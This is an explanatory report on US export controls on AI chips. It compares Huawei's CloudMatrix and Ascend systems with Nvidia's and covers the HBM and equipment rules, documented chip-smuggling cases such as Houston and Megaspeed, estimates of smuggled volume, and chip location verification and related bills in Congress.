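The Chinese processors that Beijing favours over the H200 come mainly from Huawei, a maker of phones and telecoms equipment that has been on the Entity List since 2019. Huawei's AI accelerators, called Ascend, are much slower than Nvidia's best, so the company connects hundreds of them with a fast network and sells them as one machine. This works only if Huawei can get enough chips, so the United States has restricted the equipment for making them since 2022 and the memory that goes into them since 2024.

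### The CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's best-known machine of this kind contains 384 Ascend 910C accelerators and 192 ordinary processors. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Huawei engineers, describes its construction. Each accelerator packages two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with eight stacks of HBM. Eight accelerators and four ordinary processors make a server. The 48 servers fill 12 cabinets, and four more cabinets hold network switches.

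Nvidia's rival, the GB200 NVL72, puts 72 accelerators in a single cabinet, joined by short copper cables. Copper cannot carry such fast signals between the 16 cabinets of Huawei's machine, so Huawei used light. The machine needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back, according to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, published by SemiAnalysis. They say Nvidia dropped a 256-chip design from 2022 because its many transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei accepted those problems and got a network on which two chips in different servers exchange data almost as fast as two in the same server. Zuo and colleagues put the loss of speed at under 3 per cent and the extra delay at less than a microsecond.

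The table compares the two machines. Most of the figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which relied on SemiAnalysis. The power figures are estimates for the whole system, including the network.

| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Speed of each, 16-bit, teraflops | 2,500 | 780 | 0.31 |
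| Total speed, 16-bit, petaflops | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| HBM, terabytes | 13.8 | 49.2 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1 |
| Power, kilowatts | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |
| Accelerators per petaflops | 0.40 | 1.28 | 3.2 |
| Watts per teraflops | 0.81 | 1.87 | 2.3 |

Huawei therefore needs 3.2 times as many accelerators and 2.3 times as much electricity as Nvidia to reach the same speed. Patel and colleagues put the electricity figure slightly higher, at 2.5 times.

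Without counting multiplications by zero that a chip can skip, Huawei's machine is faster than Nvidia's rack in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic but slower in 4-bit. Nvidia does count them when it advertises 360 petaflops for its rack in 16-bit arithmetic, twice the figure in the table. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* points out that Nvidia's rack is faster in shorter formats. In 4-bit arithmetic it reaches 720 petaflops without the skipped multiplications, based on the 10,000 teraflops per chip listed in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell*. The Ascend 910C has 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic but no faster 4-bit mode. The efficiency figures in Huawei's paper imply about 1,500 teraflops per chip in 8-bit arithmetic, or 577 petaflops for the machine.

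Huawei's engineers also tested the machine on DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Each Ascend 910C generated 1,943 tokens a second while serving many users, with no user waiting more than 50 milliseconds for a token. DeepSeek had reported an average of 1,850 tokens a second for each H800, Nvidia's 2023 export chip, in its own service. The two chips roughly match at this task, though DeepSeek measured real traffic and Huawei ran a controlled test. When the engineers cut the limit on waiting to 15 milliseconds, each Ascend's speed fell to 538 tokens a second.

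The fast network made this possible. Like V3, DeepSeek-R1 is divided into experts, and each token is processed by eight of them. DeepSeek spread the experts over 144 H800s, with several on each. Huawei spread them over 320 dies with one expert each, so each die had less work but nearly every token had to cross the network.

Zuo and colleagues compared their results with the H100 and H800 but not with the GB200. A Huawei scientist said the company published the paper "to build confidence within the domestic technology ecosystem", according to *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* in Tom's Hardware. The paper's figures are probably the best Huawei could get.

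### Cheap electricity and scarce silicon

Nvidia's racks would draw about 242 kilowatts to deliver the same 300 petaflops, 317 fewer than the CloudMatrix. Over a year of continuous running, the difference comes to about 2.8 million kilowatt-hours. That electricity would cost about $156,000 at $56 per thousand kilowatt-hours, which Tom's Hardware gives as the 2025 price in some Chinese regions.

The chips cost far more than the electricity they waste. By September 2026 an Ascend 910C sold for more than 110,000 yuan (about $16,400), according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), a Russian report based on Reuters. At that price, 384 of them cost $6.3 million. The wasted electricity adds about 2.5 per cent of that each year, or about 12.5 per cent over five years.

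Inefficient chips matter more where a data centre cannot get enough electricity, because the extra power they use is unavailable for other chips. Patel and colleagues argue that American AI companies face this limit and Chinese ones do not, because China has added generating capacity since 2011 equal to that of the entire American grid. As with LineShine, China has enough electricity to run less efficient hardware.

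China is short of dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Huawei's design uses a lot of both. A CloudMatrix has 384 chips, each with two dies and eight stacks of HBM, for a total of 768 dies and 3,072 stacks. Nvidia's chips have as many dies and stacks each, but 120 of them would give the same speed with only 240 dies and 960 stacks. Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by using 3.2 times as many dies and HBM stacks, the parts it finds hardest to get.

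### The Ascend systems of 2026

Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had installed more than 1,000 of its Ascend 910C "supernodes", its name for machines like the CloudMatrix, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each had 384 accelerators, together they would be as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as about 300,000 H100s.

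Huawei's next generation of chips, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions: the 950PR for running models and the 950DT for training them. Huawei planned to rent out clusters of Ascend 950s in China from 30 September and abroad from 30 November (TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026)). The 950PR is the only Chinese AI chip that handles FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that saves memory and time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

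In September Huawei also announced the Atlas 960E SuperPoD, which can join 4,096 chips of the following generation. Huawei (2026) gives its speed as 8 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. The company moved the optics from separate plug-in modules to units mounted close to the processors. Huawei says 5,500 of these units replace 48,000 ordinary modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) reports that the training version of the chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned.

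The individual chips have improved much less than the machines. A cluster of 4,096 Ascend 960s that reaches eight exaflops gets about 1.95 petaflops from each chip, two-fifths of the 8-bit speed of the Nvidia chip in the GB200. Huawei says the 960 is roughly twice as fast as the 950, so the 950 must reach only about one petaflops. The older 910C reaches 1.5 petaflops, although that figure is for whole numbers and the 950's is for FP8. Huawei has reason to accept a slower chip because it can no longer get the 910C's dies from the factory that made most of them.

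### Where the 910C came from

Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that Huawei designed the 910C in China but relied heavily on foreign factories to make it. TSMC had made the dies in every Ascend 910B and 910C that the US government, the research firm TechInsights and others had obtained. TSMC was not allowed to make such chips for Huawei, but according to Patel and colleagues, Huawei got the dies by buying about $500 million of wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips, through Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

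By one estimate, TSMC had supplied 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of Huawei's single-die 910B chips and 1.05 million of its 910C chips. By the same estimate, Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mostly from Samsung in South Korea, before the United States restricted its export to China.

The stocks of foreign dies and memory match closely. The 910C has four stacks of memory per die, and if the 910B does too, 2.9 million dies need 11.6 million stacks. That would leave only 1.4 million stacks, enough for about 175,000 more 910Cs. If the estimates are right, Huawei could get through 2025 on foreign dies and memory, but any large output after that needs a new source of both. The CloudMatrix was therefore much better evidence of Huawei's skill with networks than of what Chinese factories could make.

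### Controls on chipmaking equipment

Lithography machines use light to print a chip's circuits on a wafer, layer by layer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. SMIC cannot buy them, so it prints the finest patterns by exposing the same layer several times on older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. The repeated exposures take longer, and each must line up with the one before to within a few nanometres, so misalignment ruins more chips. SMIC makes the 950PR this way, and Tom's Hardware reports that it gets far fewer working dies per wafer than TSMC.

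The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first required licences for equipment used to make advanced chips in October 2022 and widened the list a year later. By December 2024 it had found that Chinese factories were still buying equipment made outside the United States with American technology, according to its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS responded with two more foreign direct product rules, one for the most sensitive equipment and one for sales to certain companies on the Entity List.

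These rules can apply to nearly all chipmaking equipment, because it almost always contains a chip and BIS presumes that an American tool helped make that chip. A machine built in South Korea or Singapore from local designs can need an American licence because of a chip in its control unit. BIS exempted countries that can impose their own controls, including Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's lithography equipment. In January 2025 it added controls on parts and software that improve the precision of deep-ultraviolet machines, because these help factories that have to print each layer several times.

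Chipmaking equipment is easier to control than chips in some ways. Lithography machines are the size of a bus, few companies make them, and the manufacturer has to service them regularly. But China had years to prepare. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC and CXMT, the main Chinese maker of working memory, had received tens of billions of dollars' worth of tools. The two chipmakers were also still buying chemicals that only foreign suppliers made.

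### The control on HBM

The December 2024 rule also covered HBM itself. BIS chose a threshold based on bandwidth density, the speed of a memory stack divided by the area it covers:

bandwidth density = gigabytes a second ÷ square millimetres.

A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs a licence for China if its bandwidth density, measured in gigabytes a second per square millimetre, is above 2. Each stack in the Ascend 910C delivers about 400 gigabytes a second on an area of roughly 110 square millimetres, a density of about 3.6. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production was above the limit, while ordinary memory chips are far below it. It used density instead of speed alone so that manufacturers could not get around the rule with more and smaller stacks. The foreign direct product rule extends the control to stacks made in South Korea, and BIS presumes that it will refuse licences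 for Chinese-owned buyers.

BIS deliberately exempted HBM already packaged with a processor from the rule if processing is the package's main function, because the limits on finished chips apply instead. Those limits depend on arithmetic speed, so they allow a slow processor with fast memory. According to Patel and colleagues, a Taiwanese company used this gap to ship Samsung's HBM to China packaged with a cheap, slow logic die, and buyers there melted the solder and removed the memory. Patel and colleagues thought the manufacturer had used weak solder on purpose to make this easy.

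BIS also wanted to stop Chinese factories from making HBM. Its existing controls on memory factories depended on how fine the circuits were, but a factory can increase a chip's memory density by stacking layers without making the circuits finer. BIS therefore redefined advanced memory by cell size and density. Six weeks later it had to change both thresholds to cover more factories, because the original figures came from an industry roadmap that did not match the chips on sale.

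### Making foundries check their customers

A foundry makes chips that other companies design, and it may not know what they are for. Before 2025 BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any design with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. A customer could order a die with slightly fewer transistors and have another company package two such dies together. The customer could also misstate the chip's performance, and some contracts prevented the foundry from examining the design to check.

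Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) reversed the burden of proof. From January 2025, a foundry had to presume that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a finer one was a restricted AI chip, unless one of three conditions applied:

- The designer is on a list that BIS has approved, which began with 33 companies such as Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm, or it comes from Taiwan or an allied country and lets the foundry report its orders to BIS.
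- The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and confirms that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on another approved list confirms the same.

The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the number its process can fit into a square millimetre. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 90 million, so a die reaches the 30-billion limit at about 330 square millimetres. A die in the Ascend 910C covers about 665 square millimetres and would count as having 60 billion transistors. Splitting a design between two dies in one package does not avoid the limit, because their transistors are counted together.

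The rule refers to Chinese buyers who used shell companies and intermediaries, but it does not mention Huawei. Foundries also had to ask new customers standard questions, such as whether a freight company was the final destination or whether someone seemed to be paying too much. BIS expected only about 375 more licence applications a year. The new rule closes the route through TSMC better than the earlier one did, because a foundry can measure a die without trusting the customer, but it does nothing about dies that SMIC makes in China.

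### How much Huawei can make

Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs that year and expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The two figures are roughly consistent. CNews reports that the 950PR's price was 60,000 yuan at the start of the year and more than 80,000 by September. At those prices, 750,000 chips would bring in $7 billion to $9 billion if Huawei met its target, and the 910C and 950DT could account for the rest. Tom's Hardware expected 750,000 chips to fall short of demand.

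A rough estimate suggests that memory may limit Huawei at least as much as wafers do. SMIC planned a fivefold increase in its most advanced production to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies that it started from about 20,000. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size. If only one in five worked, 20,000 wafers a month would still give 3.8 million good dies a year, enough for 1.9 million chips with two dies each. The estimate is rough because SMIC's lines also make phone processors and chips for other companies, and outsiders don't know the true yield.

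Huawei says the two versions of the 950 use its own HBM but does not say who makes it. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume in November 2026. Patel and colleagues had expected CXMT to be doing so by about April. CNews reports that Chinese companies have been buying HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron on the grey market since the December 2024 rule. Prices of Chinese AI chips rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, which Reuters' sources blamed on the cost of HBM.

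Estimates of the gap with the United States are much less precise than these prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Huawei's output falls from 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2 per cent in 2027. The target of 750,000 950PRs gives a second estimate. At one petaflops each in 8-bit arithmetic, these chips would equal about 370,000 H100s, or about 2.5 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock.

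Both figures cover only Huawei. Chinese companies also have H800s, H20s, some H200s and chips from Cambricon and other domestic makers, and they rent Nvidia chips abroad. American companies use Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. The gap in computing power between the United States and China is therefore probably smaller than the gap between Nvidia and Huawei, but how much smaller is uncertain.

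### Whether the controls slow China or speed it up

Supporters of concentrating on equipment and memory argue that controls on finished chips are easier to evade. Accelerators are small and pass through thousands of dealers, while a few companies make advanced equipment and only three make most of the world's HBM. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them, which does not help if China cannot make enough dies and memory. Supporters can also point out that over the last two years Huawei got more computing power from TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory than from anything made in China.

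That history also shows that the controls on parts had gaps. Huawei stockpiled millions of HBM stacks before the rule restricting them and, if Patel and colleagues are right, got more afterwards by melting them off decoy packages. BIS said that Chinese factories had kept buying foreign equipment. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC's output could grow enormously if the United States did not effectively restrict HBM, equipment, servicing and chemicals.

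The opposing view, close to Jensen Huang's, is that the controls pushed Nvidia's Chinese customers to domestic chipmakers. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) expected the two companies to dominate sales, and Tom's Hardware reported a similar forecast in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Software is also moving to Chinese chips. DeepSeek designed its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Ascend chips and gave early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have placed large orders with Huawei, which can use the income to develop its next chip.

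This is real progress, but market share is poor evidence of it. If Nvidia leaves the Chinese market, the Chinese share approaches 100 per cent even if Chinese factories make no more chips. BIS also notes that Chinese leaders have wanted an independent chip industry for decades, so some of the investment would have happened anyway. Beijing's instructions to buy Chinese chips make it even harder to tell how much of the demand the American controls created.

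If the controls are speeding up China's progress, Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's should rise from its 2025 level of 5.3 per cent. If the controls on equipment and memory are working, that share should fall towards 2.2 per cent. Teardowns of Huawei's 950 and 960 chips would show whether Chinese factories made the dies and HBM or whether the chips depend on old stocks and smuggled parts.

Comparing different products from the same Chinese companies would also help, since the products share managers, engineers and subsidies. Chinese makers of ordinary memory had a record year in 2026, while HBM remained out of reach in volume. That favours the view that controls slow the products they target, although HBM is also harder to make and Chinese companies started on it later. If CXMT began supplying HBM in large quantities within a year or two, the other view would look much stronger.

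Prices are a faster but less reliable signal. Chinese accelerators should get cheaper relative to foreign ones as domestic production catches up, but in 2026 they became more expensive. HBM prices also rose worldwide, so some of the increase was unrelated to export controls. Huawei's deliveries in 2027 will be more informative because the TSMC dies and stockpiled memory should have run out by then.

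## Smuggled chips

Huawei's clusters were one answer to the shortage of Nvidia chips in China, and smuggling in Nvidia chips was another. Many developers preferred Nvidia chips because their software already ran on them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts 22 notable AI models that Chinese organisations had built on their own by early 2025 and whose hardware was known. Developers had trained only two of them on Chinese chips. The other 20 did not necessarily use smuggled chips, since many Nvidia chips had been legal to buy at first.

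### Why a server is easy to divert

Cray could keep track of every supercomputer it sold, but a server with eight H100s fits on a pallet and looks much like any other server. Nvidia sells accelerators by the million, largely through companies such as Lenovo and Supermicro, which build them into servers. Their customers may resell the servers, and after two or three sales, Nvidia and the server maker may no longer know who has the chips.

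Owners of smuggled chips can also manage without the maker's repairs, unlike Cray's customers. Nvidia told The Wire China, a news magazine, that it does not support or repair restricted products, and that trying to build data centres from smuggled ones is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". This argument is more persuasive for a data centre with 100,000 chips than for a cluster of a thousand, whose owner can keep a few dozen spares and run the same programs as everybody else.

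Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips inside China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so dealers can advertise them. CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 offers.

Court papers and press reports describe similar routes. A trading company in the United States, or in a country to which exports need no licence, orders the servers and names a false customer. Freight companies then carry the goods to China, often under a false description. Soviet agencies and a Russian weapons laboratory earlier obtained American computers by misleading the sellers.

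Smuggling raises the price of chips. Epoch AI cites one reported order in which servers that cost about $50 million from the maker sold for $103 million, and another in which $180 million worth sold for $230 million. The buyers paid about 106 and 28 per cent extra, respectively, and had no warranty.

### The Houston case

On 8 December 2025, federal prosecutors in Houston announced what they called the first conviction for diverting AI chips. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty on 10 October to smuggling and unlawful export, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. More than $50 million was wired from China to pay for them. Hsu faced up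 to ten years in prison.

The Wire China reconstructed the purchases from court papers. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 accelerators from Lenovo and gave the company false information about who would use them. The first order, worth $10.8 million, reached Hong Kong through Singapore in late 2024. In February 2025, BIS agents stopped the next shipment in Atlanta. In May, after a tip, they found more chips in a New Jersey warehouse, where workers were covering Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The court papers contain no suggestion that Lenovo took part, and Lenovo said the customer had falsified its identity and paperwork.

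Epoch AI, citing the plea agreement, puts the number of chips that got through at 1,776, about a quarter of the order. According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth reached China. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney as saying his office had kept about $100 million worth from leaving.

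Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes of this size could not supply the largest AI developers, who need hundreds of thousands of chips. But research institutes and military users run simulations on smaller clusters. If all 1,776 chips were H100s and were installed in one building, their peak performance would be about 119 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, enough to meet the US definition of a supercomputer. Nvidia replied that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military.

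Prosecutors also charged two other men over related shipments, and both pleaded not guilty. On the day of the announcement, President Trump approved sales of the H200, one of the two models in the case, but so few arrived that they probably did little to reduce demand for smuggled ones.

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. They did not charge the company itself. A contractor pleaded guilty in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. That month, police also arrested the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of sending China more than $300 million worth of hardware that he had declared for Malaysia and Singapore. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme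 sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order in the indictment, of 27 servers for about $7.6 million.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company founded in 2023, rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, partly to Chinese customers. By November 2025, it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Renting these chips to Chinese companies was generally legal at the time, but investigators want to know whether some of the chips themselves went to China.

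The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. Also in June, American agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports these dates from a joint statement by the two departments.

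The main public evidence of diversion is that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 accelerators, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000, according to the Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at sites the inventory did not cover. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them was diverted. Jensen Huang said in November 2026 that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

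Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export rules. It has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and count its chips. Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, and Malaysia is looking into whether the chips then left the country. By early December 2026, nobody had announced charges against the company in the United States.

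The US government argued about why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said publicly that the Commerce Department should have listed it earlier. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* quotes him as saying that Commerce "had the pen". President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and later backed Lutnick. The delay was part of a wider pause. BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and Reuters had reported that the administration was holding back more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and CXMT, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

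BIS listed Megaspeed and six linked companies, including a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, on 23 November, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive the same day, 11 days after he resigned amid the controversy. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that the entries lacked the usual footnote that extends a listing to foreign-made goods, such as the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia. BIS rejected this reading and said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful.

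Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, so the listing mainly affects other suppliers, such as companies that sell servers and spare parts. If any chips were sent to China, the listing came too late to stop them.

### Estimates of the total

Because smugglers do not report their sales, researchers start from known cases and guess how many others there are. CNAS modelled two routes for 2024: small resellers that ship chips through shell companies, and cloud companies that buy large numbers openly and send some on. It gave each uncertain quantity, such as the number of companies and the size of their orders, a range of plausible values, then ran the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. The median result was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

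Epoch AI's estimate also covers 2025, and it counts chips in H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* An A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and a Blackwell B200 as about two and a half.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up the quantities given in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then corrected for false allegations, shipments that never arrived, and smuggling that nobody noticed. The last correction matters most. If investigators and journalists notice a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is four times what they know about, and if they notice 80 per cent, it is 1.25 times. Epoch AI's central estimate was that they notice about a quarter, partly because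 authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud at roughly similar rates.

One estimate of smuggling multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The median for the two years is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 when estimated from the export end.

The table shows the published estimates in H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI compared them, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. ChinaTalk's analyst based his 2025 figure on the CNAS estimate for 2024.

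| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | based on CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates share methods and press reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations make up 89 per cent of Epoch AI's 282,000, and Megaspeed alone makes up 39 per cent. The guilty plea of October 2026 strengthens the Supermicro part, but the indictment firmly identifies only $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers as having reached China.

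Trade statistics offer a partly independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price in the Los Angeles indictment, about $280,000 a server, the difference would buy about 11,000 servers, or about 90,000 chips if each server held eight. Customs offices often record different origins for the same goods, so the gap does not prove smuggling, but its size is consistent with large-scale smuggling through one country.

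Counts of documented shipments are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million, in trade records from 2023 to 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about half a year. C4ADS considers these figures almost certainly too low because it counted only chips named in the documents.

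Epoch AI puts the known cases at roughly a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made at home, which implies that those two sources supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then be about a third of China's stock at Epoch's median estimate, about a fifth at the low end of its range, and well over half at the high end. At the median, they would have three times the combined arithmetic speed of all the H20s that China imported before the 2025 ban.

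CNAS's estimate for 2024 is lower, with smuggled chips making up about 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year (range 1 to 40 per cent). The larger number of Blackwell chips in 2025 may explain part of the difference.

By the median estimate, the smuggled chips were only about 3 per cent of the world's stock, roughly what the American company xAI owned at the time. So smuggling probably increased China's computing power much more than it narrowed the gap with the United States.

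### More inspectors

BIS had a budget of $191 million when CNAS published its paper, and the White House had asked Congress to give it $313 million for 2026. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than twice what BIS spent each year on enforcing export controls. BIS has also lost experienced staff since early 2025, according to The Wire China.

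More inspectors would help only if they could identify the equipment they were inspecting. Inspectors in the 1990s could at least confirm that a computer was in place. In the Supermicro case, according to the indictment, the contractor helped set up dummy servers for a Commerce Department officer to inspect in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China.

CNAS also proposed that sellers notify BIS whenever they export a controlled chip or the chip changes owner abroad. BIS could then compare this record with what inspectors found. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia's sales and site inventories provided such a record, but only after BIS had become suspicious.

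### How a chip could prove where it is

A chip could also report its own location. The most demanding method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns the signed number. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres, which rules out China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer.

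A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer as long as the key stays inside the chip. The location check can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but a slow reply doesn't show whether the chip has been moved. The check also requires trusted servers near the places where customers keep their chips.

Nvidia already has software that does something similar. Its Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in 2025, collects data from servers and uses network delays to estimate where the chips are. Customers install it themselves and can read its code, and Nvidia cannot use it to switch a chip off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it would do little against smuggling because operators could decline to install it.

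On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the tool covered more than 100,000 accelerators, and Nvidia also planned physical inspections after delivery. Nvidia did not say what would happen to customers who refused. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia set no deadline either, and that the tool can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only on Blackwell and newer models. It cannot do this for H100s and H200s, the chips in the Houston case.

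The software can expose the buyer on record, who would have to explain why some of the chips had stopped reporting, but it cannot find a stolen chip because a smuggler will not install it. Exposing the buyer would have been useful with Megaspeed, but much less so with a shell company like Hao Global, which had almost no assets and no data centre to inspect.

### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make a check of this kind a condition of export. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not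 respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's announcement of 30 November makes the industry's objection harder to sustain, at least for the newer chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The committee's text is looser than the location-verification law its sponsors presented. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The mechanism could be software, hardware or periodic audits at the customer's site. The bill would also require chip companies to report suspected diversion. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the bill does not force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off, and that the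 Commerce Secretary can waive some of the rules if they would harm American competitiveness.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the word "periodic" because a company that knows when the auditors are coming can move its chips beforehand. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to prevent this kind of evasion. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the dummy servers support the point.

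A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. The Senate passed it in May 2026, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, and it then went to the House. The tip about the New Jersey warehouse suggests that informants can be worth paying.

By 4 December 2026, leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. None of the three was law yet, and the White House could still lobby for changes. The AI Overwatch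 Act also has provisions on remote access, because a location check does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia.

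## Renting computing power in other countries

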